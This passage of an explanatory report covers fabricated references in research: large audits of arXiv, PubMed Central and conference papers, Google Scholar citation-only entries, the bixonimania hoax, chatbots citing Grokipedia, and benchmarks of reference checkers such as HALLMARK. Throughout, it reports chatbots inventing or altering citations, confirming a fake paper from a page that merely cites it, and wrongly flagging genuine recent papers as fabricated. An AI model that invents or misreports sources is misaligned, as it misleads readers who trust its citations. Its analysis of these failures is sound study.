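Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many invented references get into papers. Their audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, while earlier audits mostly covered a few AI conferences. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles, and three preprint archives: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

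The researchers checked references by their titles, in four steps:

1. A program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to non-academic material, such as news articles, blog posts and industry reports. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The model extracted the titles again from references that the software had garbled, and the program repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
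4. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar.

A reference that is still unmatched after all this may be invented, but it may also be a real work that the databases lack or a title that the software cut short. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to label individual references. Until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the unmatched share had been fairly stable, and they assumed that it consisted entirely of ordinary errors. They used this share as a baseline and attributed any later rise to language models. The estimated number of invented references in month t is

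Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ

where Rₜ is the number of references that month and εₜ is the rise in the unmatched share, after allowing for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite. The table shows the estimates for August 2025.

| Archive | Papers checked | References | Excess unmatched | Invented references in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
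| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. The figure is less exact than it looks, because they projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve, and nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked one paper in ten and apparently scaled up the result.

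Slow indexing could also explain part of the rise. Authors writing in 2025 cite papers from that year, which databases may not have added yet, while papers cited in 2022 have had three years to appear. But the supplement to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a manual check that supports the estimates. Eight students searched the internet for 100 unmatched references from each archive, without using language models, and the share that did not exist was roughly what the method predicted. On arXiv, the rate of invented references was also higher in subfields where more abstracts looked AI-written (correlation 0.44).

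Because the program compares only titles, this is an approximate count of fabricated references. It includes corrupted references in which a model replaced a real paper's title, as Claude did in Olivia Chen's declaration. It misses references that pair a real title with invented authors, like many of those that Denny and colleagues found. It also doesn't cover citations of company reports and blog posts.

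Computer science, which includes most research on language models, and the social sciences had among the highest rates of invented references. Most affected papers contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. So even if a paper's first few references are real, others may be invented.

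Recognising an author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. When the names in an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear on the site. Zhao and colleagues were able to examine 30,981 of these. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were invented, compared with 0.39% in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

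Moderators' job is to decide whether a submission is suitable for arXiv, not to check its reference list, so this doesn't show that they are bad at spotting invented references. They often decide from the title and abstract, and sometimes after software has flagged the submission.

Editors and reviewers read the whole paper, yet an estimated 85.3% of the invented references in a set of 2,241 preprints were still there in the published version. To select this set, Zhao and colleagues started with the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that contained at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and 2,241 of the published versions were available in PubMed Central.

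That figure probably makes journals look worse than they are. A paper that is rejected because of its references and never accepted elsewhere is not among the 2,241. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, said she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker to publishers, said the checker flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. He takes this as a sign that publishers catch many of them, though journals also reject many papers for other reasons.

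Still, the 85.3% means that when a journal decides to publish a paper, its reviewers and editors rarely remove the invented references. Finding Brandt and Keller in the reference list of a peer-reviewed article does not show that a reviewer looked it up.

### A lookup that finds only other reference lists

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' references. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to documents it already has. When it can't find a match, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". Such an entry has a citation count but usually no abstract or link to the full text.

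These entries are useful when a work is real but isn't online, or isn't the kind of document that Google Scholar indexes. Tay's own blog posts have entries because scholars have cited the posts. But an invented reference can also get an entry by being cited, and it looks much the same as an entry for a real work.

Zhao and colleagues found that such cases are becoming more common. They counted references that matched no real publication but that Google Scholar listed as a citation or found in the text of another paper. The share of these citation-only entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. Some will be obscure but real works, and the count includes titles that appear in just one other paper. But there is no obvious reason why obscure real works would suddenly become much more common in 2024, so many of the new entries are probably invented.

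The problem also affects the audit that measured it. To avoid counting obscure works as invented, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed at least three citations to it or found its title in at least three records. The audit would therefore have counted Brandt and Keller as real if three papers had cited it. This makes the estimate of invented references too low, and the error will grow if such references spread from paper to paper.

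Tay describes a reference to a nonexistent paper that would easily have passed as real. It named two real education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, and had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to another journal's web page, which merely cited it. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its verdict varied with the prompt.

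A language model may not have invented this reference, because some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay notes that these papers are so poor that the dates may be wrong too. The reference's origin makes no difference to the person checking.

A search should therefore lead to the work itself, such as its full text or publisher's page, and not just to another document that cites it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are safer than Google Scholar in this respect because they don't seem to create entries for references they can't match. But if they match too loosely, they can link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

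But a citation-only entry isn't necessarily fake. Google Scholar may list a system card or a company's blog post only because other papers cite it. A quick search of the company's website should settle most of these cases.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, started counting fabricated references after one got into his own draft. In a Chinese interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, he told 林 (2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a journal commentary and had checked every citation because he knew that models invent references. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that the chatbot had made up and his checks had missed.

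It isn't clear whether Topaz overlooked the reference or the chatbot added it after he had checked. Either way, polishing is risky, like the formatting and drafting in the two court declarations, because the author asks for new wording and doesn't expect the sources to change. Comparing the reference lists before and after each use of the chatbot would show any additions.

Topaz and four colleagues then audited about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made freely available between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their system used each reference's identifier to retrieve the official record and compared that record with the details in the paper. It filtered out likely false alarms, partly by using a language model to separate fabrications from abbreviated titles and similar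 quirks. It then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them had the work.

The team was able to check 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did, about ten times the 2023 rate. The often-quoted twelvefold rise refers to the number of fabricated references, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

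HealthDay and ThePrint give the same total as CIDRAP, 4,046, but Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently because somebody swapped two digits. Anyone who checked only that article would confirm the wrong total, even though the source is real and generally reliable.

The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. This precision is good enough to establish a tenfold rise, but not to accuse an individual author without looking up the reference. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had tested the method on 500 records but published few details about it.

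The audit probably missed far more references than it wrongly flagged. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision but not recall, and that it left out references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if one had been attached to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' software or PubMed Central does this by mistake when matching references automatically. The team may also have missed cases by searching Google Scholar, unless it ignored citation-only entries.

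Comparing the audits suggests the undercount is large. Topaz's team verified about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive, about 20 times as much, partly because they also counted real papers with altered titles.

An analysis by Nature's news team and Grounded AI also found references to works that seem not to exist. Naddaf and Quill report that the company's software screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and that reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one such reference, or about 1.6% of the whole sample. Topaz's *Lancet* audit found a lower rate for 2025, one paper in 458, or 0.2%, so it is better evidence of how fast the problem has grown than of how big it is.

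The rise began in mid-2024, when the first papers written with language models would have come out, given the usual delay between submission and publication. But Topaz's audit couldn't determine who or what had made up the references. Changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may also have contributed, and so may paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers), which can use language models too. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers from 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

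When the team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, partly because many of the papers were recent. The publishers also may not have known about the references. Meanwhile, the references stay in the record, and Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of them.

Journals can correct a false reference when somebody notices it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature* and had a wrong identifier. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference. Cabanac noticed the error because the reference was a corrupted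 version of his own work, and nobody is in quite the same position when the cited work doesn't exist at all.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested what happens when a false source is already online. She and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screen use. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives the sequence of events:

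- In early 2024, the team published two blog posts and two preprints about the condition.
- By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean that they had it.
- Some scientists later cited the preprints in their own papers.
- The preprint server has since taken both preprints down.

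The team had made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the preprints. They gave the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and wrote in at least one preprint that the whole paper was made up. The scientists who cited the preprints can't have read them carefully.

Web search seems a likelier explanation than training for the chatbots' early answers about bixonimania. At most a few months passed between the first posts about it and those answers, which is very little time for a company to collect new text, train a model on it and release it. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that bixonimania reveals problems with how companies train models, and that may still be true. The published examples show that chatbots can repeat the hoax, but not how often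 they did.

Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. Nobody else had written about it, so a search for the word could find only the team's own pages, which all agreed. Claims about a new language model have a similar weakness. On the day a company releases a model, nearly every page about it repeats the company's announcement, so a chatbot that searches for confirmation of a claim in the announcement will find many pages that support it.

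Two tests from August 2026 gave mixed results on whether newer chatbots are harder to fool. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the US broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims about wars, AI-generated images and the royal family, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about those claims.

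The results may differ because the claims and products were different. But Full Fact's test shows that a chatbot may not find a published correction or give it enough weight. Most false claims about language models are never fact-checked.

### Grokipedia as a source

A model's mistake can become a source without being published in a journal. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with 885,279 articles written by the company's AI (Fortune, 2025). Many of the articles cite Wikipedia, which Musk intended Grokipedia to replace.

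Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. Tech Digest reports that the Guardian asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. Some questions were about links between Iran's government and a telecoms company, and about the historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. In its answers about Evans, ChatGPT repeated claims that the Guardian had already refuted, according to DigiBangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI's Grokipedia in Responses*. It did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered subjects such as the attack on the US Capitol. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a variety of public sources and viewpoints.

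heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Anthropic's Claude cited the encyclopedia too. The marketing software company Ahrefs found references to it in about 8,600 answers from Gemini and 7,700 from Copilot, but only two from Perplexity, according to Storyboard18. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which chatbot is most likely to cite it.

Citing Grokipedia is sometimes reasonable. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, finds that AI is good at uncovering details from obscure parts of the internet, despite its errors. But chatbots seem to use Grokipedia most for obscure subjects, where readers are least likely to notice an error and have few other sources to check it against.

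The same statement in Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a ChatGPT answer may come from one source rather than three, because Grokipedia may have taken it from Wikipedia and ChatGPT may have taken it from Grokipedia. Asking a different company's chatbot doesn't help if that chatbot relies on an article that the first company's model wrote.

The problem is worse when the claim is about a language model. If a person asks ChatGPT to check a claim about Claude, the answer could be based on an article written by Grok, which competes with both. If the claim is about Grok, the source could be Grok's description of itself, presented as an encyclopedia article. The link at least shows where the claim came from, so a reader can open the article and look for its source.

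### Circular reporting before chatbots

Invented sources were circulating long before chatbots. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, tried to find a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" and found that neither the paper nor its journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. Retraction Watch reported in *The "phantom reference"* (2017) that Web of Science, a major citation database, had recorded almost 400 citations to the paper. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) blames careless writing, poor quality control and possibly a software fault for the reference's spread.

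Topaz told 林 that citation errors used to be careless mistakes about real articles, whereas AI now produces references to articles that don't exist. That is mostly right, but the Elsevier example shows that people could also pass on a reference to a nonexistent article hundreds of times without AI.

Wikipedia has long had a similar problem, sometimes called "citogenesis". Someone adds an unsupported statement to an article, a journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist as the source. The statement now has a respectable reference, but that reference took it from Wikipedia. The same circularity occurred when ChatGPT confirmed the Williamson and Piattoeva reference from a page that cited it.

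Readers can usually detect circular sourcing on Wikipedia because the site keeps a public history of every edit. If a statement was on Wikipedia before the news article cited for it appeared, the article may have copied it. Conversations with chatbots are normally private, so readers can't search them to check whether a model invented a reference.

The number and variety of invented references are new. Elsevier's example was a single title that appeared in hundreds of papers, and once Kroonenberg's discovery became known, anyone who searched for the title could find out that it was fake. A model invents a different title each time and fits it to the subject. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, Topaz's team found that 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated, all specific to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. No one will write an article exposing each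 one. But most are too new to have 400 citations, so a careful reader may still notice that the title appears in only one or two reference lists.

The program doing the lookup can now also mistake a citation for evidence that a paper exists. A person who opens a page that cites the paper can see that it is only a reference list. A chatbot may reduce the same page to a sentence saying that the paper exists, and a reader who doesn't open the link will miss the problem.

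Topaz also worries, as do Zhao and colleagues, that future models will learn today's invented references from their training data. This seems a smaller risk for now. Tay doubts such references are common enough in training data to have much effect. If models retain little about real papers with a handful of citations, as Niimi's results suggest, they are unlikely to retain invented ones. With web search, a single page can be enough for a model to confirm an invented reference, as when ChatGPT confirmed the one Tay tested.

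## How well language models detect false references

One way to stop invented references from spreading is to have a language model check reference lists for them. The detection rate is the share of false references that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured both for twelve language models and several tools that look references up. Some models found over 90% of the false references. In most reference lists, though, false references are so rare that even the better models' flags would usually be wrong.

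### How the test works

HALLMARK is a set of 2,526 references in BibTeX, a format that stores the title, authors and other details in separate fields. Of these, 1,036 are genuine. Nearly all describe papers that five major AI conferences published from 2021 to 2023, and 35 describe preprints from February 2026. The researchers kept a reference only if they found its title in at least two databases.

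The other 1,490 references are false and come from four sources:

- A program altered genuine references, for instance by swapping in another paper's authors.
- Language models, mainly GPT-5.1, wrote fictional references, and the researchers removed any that closely resembled real papers.
- The researchers built some by hand to get past particular checks, such as references whose link works but leads to an unrelated paper.
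- Earlier audits had found 108 of them in published work.

There are 14 types of error. Some are obvious, such as a future year or authors called John Doe and Jane Smith. Others are subtle, such as the title "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

Most of the benchmark's false references are corrupted versions of real ones. Only about a quarter of the false references in the main comparison belong to types with an invented title, compared with about 70% of the 72 false references from published papers that Kim and colleagues classified. Subtle errors therefore seem to make up a larger share of false references in the benchmark than in real reference lists.

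### Results without looking anything up

In the main comparison, each model classified 513 genuine and 606 false references, one at a time and without a search tool, as "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". The rates exclude the "uncertain" answers.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
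| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 found almost as many false references as Sonnet 4.6, but mainly because it flagged most of the references it was given as false. Four small Qwen models flagged over 95% of all references, true or false.

Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for most models to detect. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the swapped authors and 58% of the altered titles. Models did much better on wholly invented works. When Kim and colleagues used references that ChatGPT had written for Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each caught 96% of the invented articles but at most a quarter of the dozen real articles with wrong authors.

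Combining models helped little. Requiring at least seven of the twelve models to flag a reference gave a detection rate of 77.9% and a false positive rate of 19.1%, both worse than Sonnet 4.6 achieved alone. Several models can also wrongly flag the same real paper. The researchers had at first mislabelled 52 real papers as false, and a majority vote of three models identified only a third of them as real.

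The rates vary with the instructions and over time. On a sample of 150 references, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%, but also cut its detection rate from 91% to 72%. Between May and September 2026, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78% to 92% and its false positive rate from 13% to 16%, although the instructions and the model's name stayed the same. Someone who asks a chatbot in their own words may get quite different rates.

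### How often a flag is right

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of references that are false to begin with. Kim and colleagues assume a base rate of 2% for papers submitted to a conference. For Sonnet 4.6 and 10,000 references, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At a base rate of 2%, 200 references are false and 9,800 are genuine.
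2. Sonnet 4.6 flags 91.6% of the false ones, which is 183.
3. It also flags 16.1% of the genuine ones, which is 1,578.
4. It therefore raises 1,761 flags, of which 183 are correct. Its precision is 183/1,761, or 10.4%, about one flag in ten.

DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly flags 182 false references and wrongly flags 6,880 genuine ones. Its precision is 182/7,062, or 2.6%, which is one flag in 39.

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and g the false positive rate,

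precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)g)

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

odds = b/(1 − b) × d/g

The first factor is the odds that a reference is false before anyone checks it, and a flag multiplies those odds by d/g. This ratio is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A flag from DeepSeek-V3.2 is therefore of little use, since it raises the chance that a reference is false from 2% to only 2.6%.

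The 2% is an assumption and may be too high. Kim and colleagues measured a rate indistinguishable from zero in real submissions, and Zhao's audit estimated that about 0.4% of references in arXiv papers were invented in August 2025. The base rate is much higher for references that a chatbot has written from memory. In Naser's audit, 17% of references failed even the looser test. The table applies the same formula to all three base rates.

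| Checker | Precision at 0.4% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7% | 16.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% | 10.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 21.0% |

The same checker is far more useful on a chatbot's answer than on a published paper. When 17% of the references are false, more than half of Sonnet 4.6's flags are right, and only 2% of the references it passes are false, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 is the better of the two for a short list from a chatbot, since looking up a few extra flags takes little time. These figures hold only if the checker's error rates stay the same, which they may not if the same model invented the references.

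### Treating one missing record as proof

Giving models access to databases unexpectedly increased false positives in this test. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five searches of CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv per reference, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6 instead used a lookup program called bibtex-updater, and its false positive rate rose from 13% to 43%.

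Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so real papers are often missing from one of them. To isolate the effect, they replaced the model with a program that searched the three databases for each title. They then compared three rules for turning the same search results into a verdict.

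| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule raises few false alarms but misses most corrupted references, because their titles are real. A good checker therefore has to flag a reference both when no database has the work and when the record it finds contradicts the reference.

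The explanation is probably incomplete. Bibtex-updater combines several databases, and flagging every reference it left undecided would give it a false positive rate of 14%, compared with 43% for Sonnet 4.6. Failed searches may have contributed, because Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key during the evaluation, and a checker can easily mistake a refused connection for a missing record.

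False positive rates also varied by conference. Averaged over 18 checkers, the rate was 44% for papers from ICML, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but only 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. None of the ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS references had a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), while all those from AAAI and CVPR did. Much of the research on language models appears at the first three conferences, so checkers are most likely to wrongly flag the kind of paper that a claim about AI tends to cite.

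### Flagging papers newer than the model

Most of the tested models treated unfamiliar papers as fake, including genuine ones published after their training cutoff. Kim and colleagues measured this with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | False positive rate, 2021–2023 papers | False positive rate, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
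| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose knowledge cutoff is September 2024, flagged 56% of the genuine papers from 2024 as false, and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is 11 months later, flagged 28% and 57%, so a later cutoff reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

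The two Claude models performed well, and not only because they had memorized the papers. Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it could not name from the title. But 15 of the 18 checkers flagged all 35 preprints from February 2026, which were newer than the training data of every model tested. In a separate test on biomedical papers from 2026, the date was the stated reason for 89% of the models' false alarms, for example that 2026 is in the future.

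Wrongly flagging recent references as fabricated is a serious problem for claims about AI, because the evidence about a new model is always recent. Brandt and Osei's invented preprint on tax questions is dated February 2026. If it were real, a chatbot without search would probably still label it fabricated, and a reader who asked might then reject a true claim. Models invent most of the recent references they write from memory, so many flags on those references will be correct, but a checker that flags every recent reference can't show which ones are real.

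Reminding a model of its knowledge cutoff and telling it to answer "uncertain" when in doubt has mixed results. GPT-5.1 stopped flagging genuine recent papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of all recent references and 53% of older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was much more useful, answering "uncertain" for 49% of recent references and 9% of older ones. For a reference from last month, "uncertain" is the right answer from a model that can't search. The reader can then look for the preprint on arXiv, which lists new papers immediately, while CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add them.

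### Database rules first, then a model

Kim and colleagues got their best results by limiting what the model had to decide. Their design has two stages:

1. Bibtex-updater applies fixed rules. It checks the DOI and year, searches several databases for the title and first author, and compares the closest match with the reference field by field. It then marks the reference as genuine, false or undecided.
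2. A language model sees only the undecided references and can make up to five lookups for each.

In the main comparison, the first stage classified 498 references as genuine and 384 as false, and left 237 undecided. Sonnet 4.6 then classified 151 of the undecided references as false and two as genuine, and left the other 84 undecided. Counting those 84 as false gives a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references were false, about one in three flagged references would actually be false.

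The researchers call this an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The error types partly match bibtex-updater's checks, so the program may do worse on errors its designers didn't anticipate. Each genuine reference also had to appear in at least two databases, which favours the program.

Sonnet 4.6 contributed very little to this result, clearing only two of the 237 undecided references. Flagging all 237 without using a model would have given a detection rate of at least 99.0% and a false positive rate of at most 4.1%. This would have worked because over 90% of the undecided references were false. It would fail on a reference list full of system cards and blog posts, which these databases often lack.

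A test on biomedical papers better shows what the model can add. In that test, bibtex-updater left 71% of the 152 genuine references undecided, and Sonnet 4.6 correctly cleared most of them. The final detection rate was 97.5%, and the false positive rate was 18.9%. The design is still sensible, but its false positive rate outside the benchmark may be several times higher than 3.7%.

### Five tools on three real documents

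In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) independently tested five freely available tools of this kind on three whole documents. They also checked 104 references from the documents by hand and found problems in 33. The rates below follow from their counts, and the last column uses the formula above.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
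|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 3.8% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 4.3% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 3.8% |

HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the genuine references than of the problematic ones, so it did no better than picking references at random. That may be partly because its designers built it for papers in one conference's format. The other four tools did better than chance, but about half their flags were wrong, even though almost a third of the references had problems.

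Many errors arose when a tool misread the references in a PDF, before any database search. Incomplete databases and limits on the number of searches caused others. The ranking of the tools is uncertain because there were only three documents, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 problem references. Badalova and Mayr advise checking every flagged reference by hand, which the conferences that screen submissions also have to do.

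The first automatic pass in İlter's audit of AI survey papers marked 49 of about 9,000 references as possible fabrications. Most of the 49 were real works, and the pass missed most of the references that İlter eventually judged fabricated.

Some published tests measure only how many false references a tool catches. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its tool on 100 references that GPTZero had confirmed as false in papers accepted at NeurIPS. The tool left 94 of them unverified, but labelled only 66 "likely hallucinated". The test included no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100.

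Neralla and colleagues also show why comparing titles isn't enough. The tool compares each reference with the closest real paper and scores the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score for the title, 25% for the authors and 15% for the journal. The false titles were often close to real ones, and mismatched authors revealed most of the fakes. But the tool labels a reference "likely hallucinated" only if it scores below 60, and a correct title alone scores 60, so a reference with a real title and entirely invented authors can never get that label.

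GPTZero's checker, which the company used on KPMG's endnotes, missed 28% of false references in tests by Shi, Sun and colleagues (*CiteAudit*, 2026). The rate was the same for the 2,500 false references that they had constructed and the 467 from real manuscripts.

### What counts as a false reference

These results are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which errors make a reference "hallucinated". *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from language-processing conferences, counts a reference as hallucinated only if no matching paper exists or at least two key details are wrong. Shi and colleagues count a reference as fake if any main detail conflicts with the official record, though they allow some differences between a preprint and its published version. The table shows how several definitions classify a reference with the right title but another paper's authors.

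| Definition | A reference is false if | Right title, wrong authors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | no work has the cited title | Not counted |
| ICML 2026 instructions | no document has a title close to the cited one | Not counted |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | no paper matches, or two key details are wrong | Not counted |
| Denny and colleagues | it contains details that are demonstrably made up | Counted |
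| Shi and colleagues | any main detail conflicts with the record | Counted |
| Kim and colleagues | it has any of 14 types of error | Counted |

Other conferences are less precise than ICML about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Kim and colleagues write that ICLR, in its account of its 2026 review, grouped nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect" details, and that the language-processing conference ACL lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them.

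Which checker looks best can depend on whether a reference counts as false when the cited paper exists but some details are wrong. On a second set of 831 references, Kim and colleagues rescored the results so that flagging any of four types of such error, such as naming the wrong conference, counted as a false accusation. The correlation between the two-stage design's verdicts and the correct answers fell from 0.94 to 0.67. Bibtex-updater used alone fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 and ranked first, because it had flagged fewer of these references.

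Someone checking a claim mainly needs to find the source, so a narrow definition of a false reference suits them better. An editor preparing a reference list for publication would also want to catch errors such as a wrong conference name.

### Newer models and unsupported claims

Models have improved since these tests, which did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 references each. When they had enough room to reason, all three found 64% of the false references and flagged at most one of the 30 genuine ones as false.

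That looks much better than GPT-5.1's result, but 30 genuine references are too few to measure precision. A model that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 10%. If 2% of references were false, about one flag in nine would be correct at a 10% false positive rate, and more than half would be correct at 1%. The genuine references were also mostly from 2021 to 2023, so the test doesn't show how these models treat new papers.

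HALLMARK and the five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested check whether a reference describes a real work accurately, not whether the work supports the claim that cites it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests models on part of that harder task, using legal citations that include misquotations and misrepresented rulings. All but one of the models found over 80% of the nonexistent cases, but none could reliably detect a wrong page number. GPT-5 did best at catching misrepresented content, and it spent 39% of its steps searching and reading rulings it had already retrieved.

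## How two AI conferences screened papers for invented references

When false references are rare, most of a reference checker's flags are wrong, so a person has to check each flag before acting on it. In 2026, two AI conferences reviewed flags this way for whole collections of papers. ICLR screened its submissions, while ACL, a conference on language processing, screened papers it had already accepted. Both publish a lot of research on language models, so a reader checking a claim about a language model will often be led to a paper from a conference like these.

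### Audits of accepted papers

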